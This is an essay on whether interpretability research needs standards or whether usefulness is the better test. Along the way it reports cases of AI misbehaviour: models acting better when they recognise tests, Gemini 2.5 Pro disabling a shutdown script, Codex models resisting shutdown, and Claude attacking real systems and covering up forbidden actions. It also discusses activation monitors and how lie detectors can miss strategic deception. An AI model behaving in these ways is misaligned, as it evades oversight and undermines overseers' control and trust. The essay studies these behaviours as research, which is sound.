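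## Is it too early for standards, or is usefulness the better test?

Auditing an explanation of a mechanism is worth the effort only if someone needs to know the mechanism. An engineer who wants to catch a model lying may accept any detector that works. Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved towards this position, often called pragmatic interpretability.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now starts from a safety goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. It then picks a proxy task that can be measured on a current model and should show progress towards the goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

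### Judging methods by results

The team changed course partly because of its own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. The team learned more from tasks with a definite outcome. For example, it predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. Autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but the team cut back its work on them.

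Google DeepMind's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better. The researchers found a serious problem with the tests despite understanding little of what was going on inside the model.

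Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. It used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. People who monitor only a model's written reasoning may therefore miss more, so the team wants monitors that read activations directly. It does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

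On the pragmatic view, a monitor needs a measured error rate, not a grade for its mechanism. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for a monitor that doesn't use interpretability. After each response, Claude assesses whether the conversation was harmful. With Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

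An operator can use such figures to plan staffing. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. The monitor would catch 780 of them, but it would also flag 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. Reviewers would have to check nearly 11,000 conversations, and only about one flag in 14 would be correct. A grade such as "Causally suggestive" would not help the operator estimate this workload.

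The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it excludes any harm that both systems missed. This matters in practice because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

### Does success on a test carry over?

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

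In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 lies, 90 contain an explicit admission and 10 don't. One detector catches every lie with an admission and no others. Another catches 90% of each kind. Both catch 90 lies, so they get the same score. If only 10 of the next 100 lies contain an admission, the first detector catches 10 and the second still catches 90.

Google DeepMind's remedy is to keep challenging the proxy by testing on different data, asking what the metric would miss, and replacing the task if it stops tracking the goal. In this example, the team would add more lies without admissions to the test data, which would distinguish the two detectors without anyone having to know how either works. But someone first has to think of the missing kind of lie, and an account of what the detector responds to can suggest which kinds to try.

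Lan and colleagues give a similar answer to people who say practical results are enough. If a model "steers well", somebody still has to define "well" and check whether the benchmark resembled the situations where people later used the method.

Joshi and colleagues use as their test case a finding by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) that probes built on sparse-autoencoder features fail when the data change. Joshi's group attributes this failure to training data that did not constrain the features enough to determine which ones should carry over. They argue that a theory of identifiability makes the failure predictable and shows what extra conditions would help prevent it.

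This case supports them less than they suggest. Google DeepMind counts its own disappointing results with such probes as a success for proxy tasks, because a test on unfamiliar data showed that the team's prediction was wrong. Joshi and colleagues also cite failures of ordinary probes under similar changes, so the problem isn't limited to autoencoders. Explaining a failure afterwards is also easier than predicting it, so a fairer test would be for the theory's supporters to say in advance which probes will keep working under which changes in the data.

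Their argument is stronger for the Sonnet 4.5 example. Subtracting the direction may have made the model behave worse because the model no longer suspected a test, or because the direction also carried concepts related to misalignment. Google DeepMind raises the second possibility in a footnote and doesn't believe it happened, but calls it important to check. Lindsey's team also found that several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it more likely to blackmail anyone. Directions that did equally well on the obvious proxy therefore had different effects on the behaviour that mattered. This is a practical case of non-identifiability, and the 8% figure can't be interpreted without addressing it.

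### Which claims need a mechanism?

The two sides are often talking about different claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This monitor catches 90% of the lies in a test set | Error rates on that set |
| This method helps auditors find hidden goals | Blind trials against simpler methods |
| The monitor will catch new kinds of lie | Tests on such lies, or evidence that it detects something they share with the old ones |
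| The model broke a rule because it thought it was in a simulation | Interventions that change this belief, and tests of other possible causes |
| These components are the model's deception mechanism | Tests of necessity, sufficiency and rival circuits |

The pragmatic argument works for the claims about test-set performance and usefulness to auditors, while Joshi and colleagues' argument works for the claims about why a model acted and which components are responsible. The two sides' actual disagreement is about new kinds of lie, where a pragmatist would collect more tests and Joshi and colleagues would ask which assumptions must hold.

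In their call for further research, Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that some uses need less identification than others. A yes-or-no classifier needs the least. Suppose one researcher describes an activation by a list of features h, and another by a remixed list Ah, where A is any invertible matrix. A classifier with weights w on the first list has an exact equivalent on the second, because

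w·h = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah),

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The monitor gives the same answers whichever list contains the model's "real" features, so its users don't need to settle that question. Steering may need the right group of related features, and editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual ones. Strict rules about naming features would therefore be excessive for many monitors and appropriate for claims about edits.

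Anthropic's new priorities include work of both kinds. Besides monitors, Lindsey describes investigations of incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation drove the decision, and they can't learn that from an error rate. A report that attributes an attack to a mistaken belief makes a causal claim about one event, and the company might retrain the model based on that claim.

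A causal explanation of a model's behaviour can sometimes be tested without looking inside the network. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction came first. They changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then always complied. This properly tested their explanation without a circuit or probe. A scope declaration should note that the result doesn't extend to every model, because another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

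The difference between a useful method and a true explanation is especially important for Anthropic's newer tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. In a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines.

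That result supports the claim that the tool helps auditors, but it doesn't show that any particular description is true. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post critical of the pragmatic approach, yogesh warns that the describing model can hallucinate the thoughts an auditor wants to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seem to recognise the risk, since they checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods. An auditor who quotes one of these descriptions in an incident report should have to check it independently too.

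Lee and colleagues (2026) take a middle position, asking that interpretability methods used for evaluation be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. These conditions don't require a complete mechanism, but they do require more than a good score on one familiar benchmark. The pragmatists should find them easy to accept, because Google DeepMind already counts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task when a project's aim is understanding. It also prefers predictions about behaviour to claims that a feature is "causally meaningful".

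### Are the methods too new to standardise?

Some researchers might accept these distinctions but still object that the field is too young for rules. Methods do change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. By October a project in the company's fellowship programme had produced a replacement, which sorts activations into clusters and mostly ignores the clusters that give poor results. A detailed rule for using the original lens would have been out of date within the year.

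Basic assumptions change too. Many researchers train sparse autoencoders because they believe in superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping patterns. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for it. In the last layer of a well-known older image model, almost none of the neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% were. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but if it holds up for language models, a standard built around autoencoder features would have led researchers to study the wrong units.

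An early standard could do harm. If a conference in 2024 had required every autoencoder paper to reach a certain reconstruction error, it would have enforced a number that Google DeepMind, one of the leading teams, later decided it couldn't interpret.

Lan and colleagues agree that good practice is still unclear and that exploration should be the norm. But they want to begin writing guidelines now, with open drafts, and they say nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tested it in practice. Waiting is also risky, because the literature may grow too large and varied to organise later. They also argue that general approaches such as activation patching and steering will outlast particular tools, much as good programming habits have outlasted many tools.

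That last reply is only partly convincing, since an approach can last while its details remain in dispute, as one of their own examples shows. They imagine auditors examining a study of a medical model that labels patients' descriptions as urgent or not urgent. The study measures success by the probability of "urgent". The auditors instead measure the logit difference between the two labels, find that several supposedly important components have little effect, and reject the study's causal conclusion.

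The two measures can disagree. Suppose the model gives equal logits to "urgent", "non-urgent" and "unclear", so each has a probability of one third, and a patch then eliminates "unclear". The probability of "urgent" rises to one half, but its logit difference from "non-urgent" is still zero. The auditors are right that the patch hasn't changed the model's preference between the two labels. But if the hospital sends an alert whenever the probability of "urgent" passes 40%, the patch has changed what happens to patients. A reporting rule would catch this change if it required authors to report both measures and explain which one matters for the intended use, but not if it required only the logit difference.

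The field's immaturity is therefore a strong argument against fixed thresholds, compulsory metrics and permanent tiers. It is a much weaker argument against asking researchers to state which model, prompts and ablation they used, because that information stays useful after a method falls out of favour. It may even become more useful, since later researchers need it to work out which old results to trust.

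Requiring usefulness can also restrict research. Google DeepMind advises researchers to limit open-ended exploration, ideally to two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that confirms what they found. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can foresee how the most important discoveries will matter, and gives Newton's and Darwin's theories as examples. The team concedes that this might be right and that some researchers should work that way. A disclosure rule would interfere less with such work because it doesn't require findings to be useful.

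In the same discussion, the commenter suggests that AI researchers once tried to understand cognition, but that the rise of deep learning put this on hold in favour of metrics that were easier to read. This history is debatable, but it gives interpretability researchers a reason to choose their own norms instead of inheriting all of machine learning's. The habit of comparing a new method with simple baselines is worth keeping, but a single score is a poor way to rank explanations if several incompatible ones can earn the same score.

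### Separate tracks for exploring and confirming

Conferences could protect exploration by accepting two kinds of paper. An exploratory paper would report something interesting and call it a hypothesis. It would need few controls, but its authors would have to say roughly how much they had tried before finding it. A confirmatory paper would test a stated hypothesis on new data, with the measure and the criterion for failure fixed in advance.

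Researchers already make this distinction informally. Anthropic labels the results in its updates as preliminary, and Google DeepMind separates exploratory projects from focused ones. But Google DeepMind lets researchers choose the proxy task for an exploratory project after they have had their insight. Testing the insight on that task is a sensible way to decide whether to continue, but success doesn't confirm the insight, because anyone who tries enough tasks will eventually succeed at one by luck.

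One project that the team supervised shows how a two-track system could separate exploratory from confirmatory work. While studying why models make up facts, the researchers came across autoencoder features that seemed to be active when a model recognised a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent answers about unfamiliar things or claim ignorance on easy questions. Google DeepMind warns that there are many ways to find a direction that disturbs a model's "I don't know", but considers this result more impressive because the researchers found the features without reference to refusals. The original work would be a strong exploratory paper. For a confirmatory paper, researchers would fix the features and steering strength, then predict the effect on a new list of names.

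Authors would be tempted to label all their work exploratory and still give it bold titles. Conferences could reject such titles, but companies and regulators can discourage the practice more strongly by refusing to base safety decisions on claims that have only been through the exploratory track.

Urgent investigations can fit this system too. Investigators can't preregister an incident that has already happened, but before they rerun the scenario, they can write down their explanation and what they expect to happen if they remove the suspected cause. A company can't wait a year to find out why its model attacked a real network, but this step might add only an afternoon if investigators control the model.
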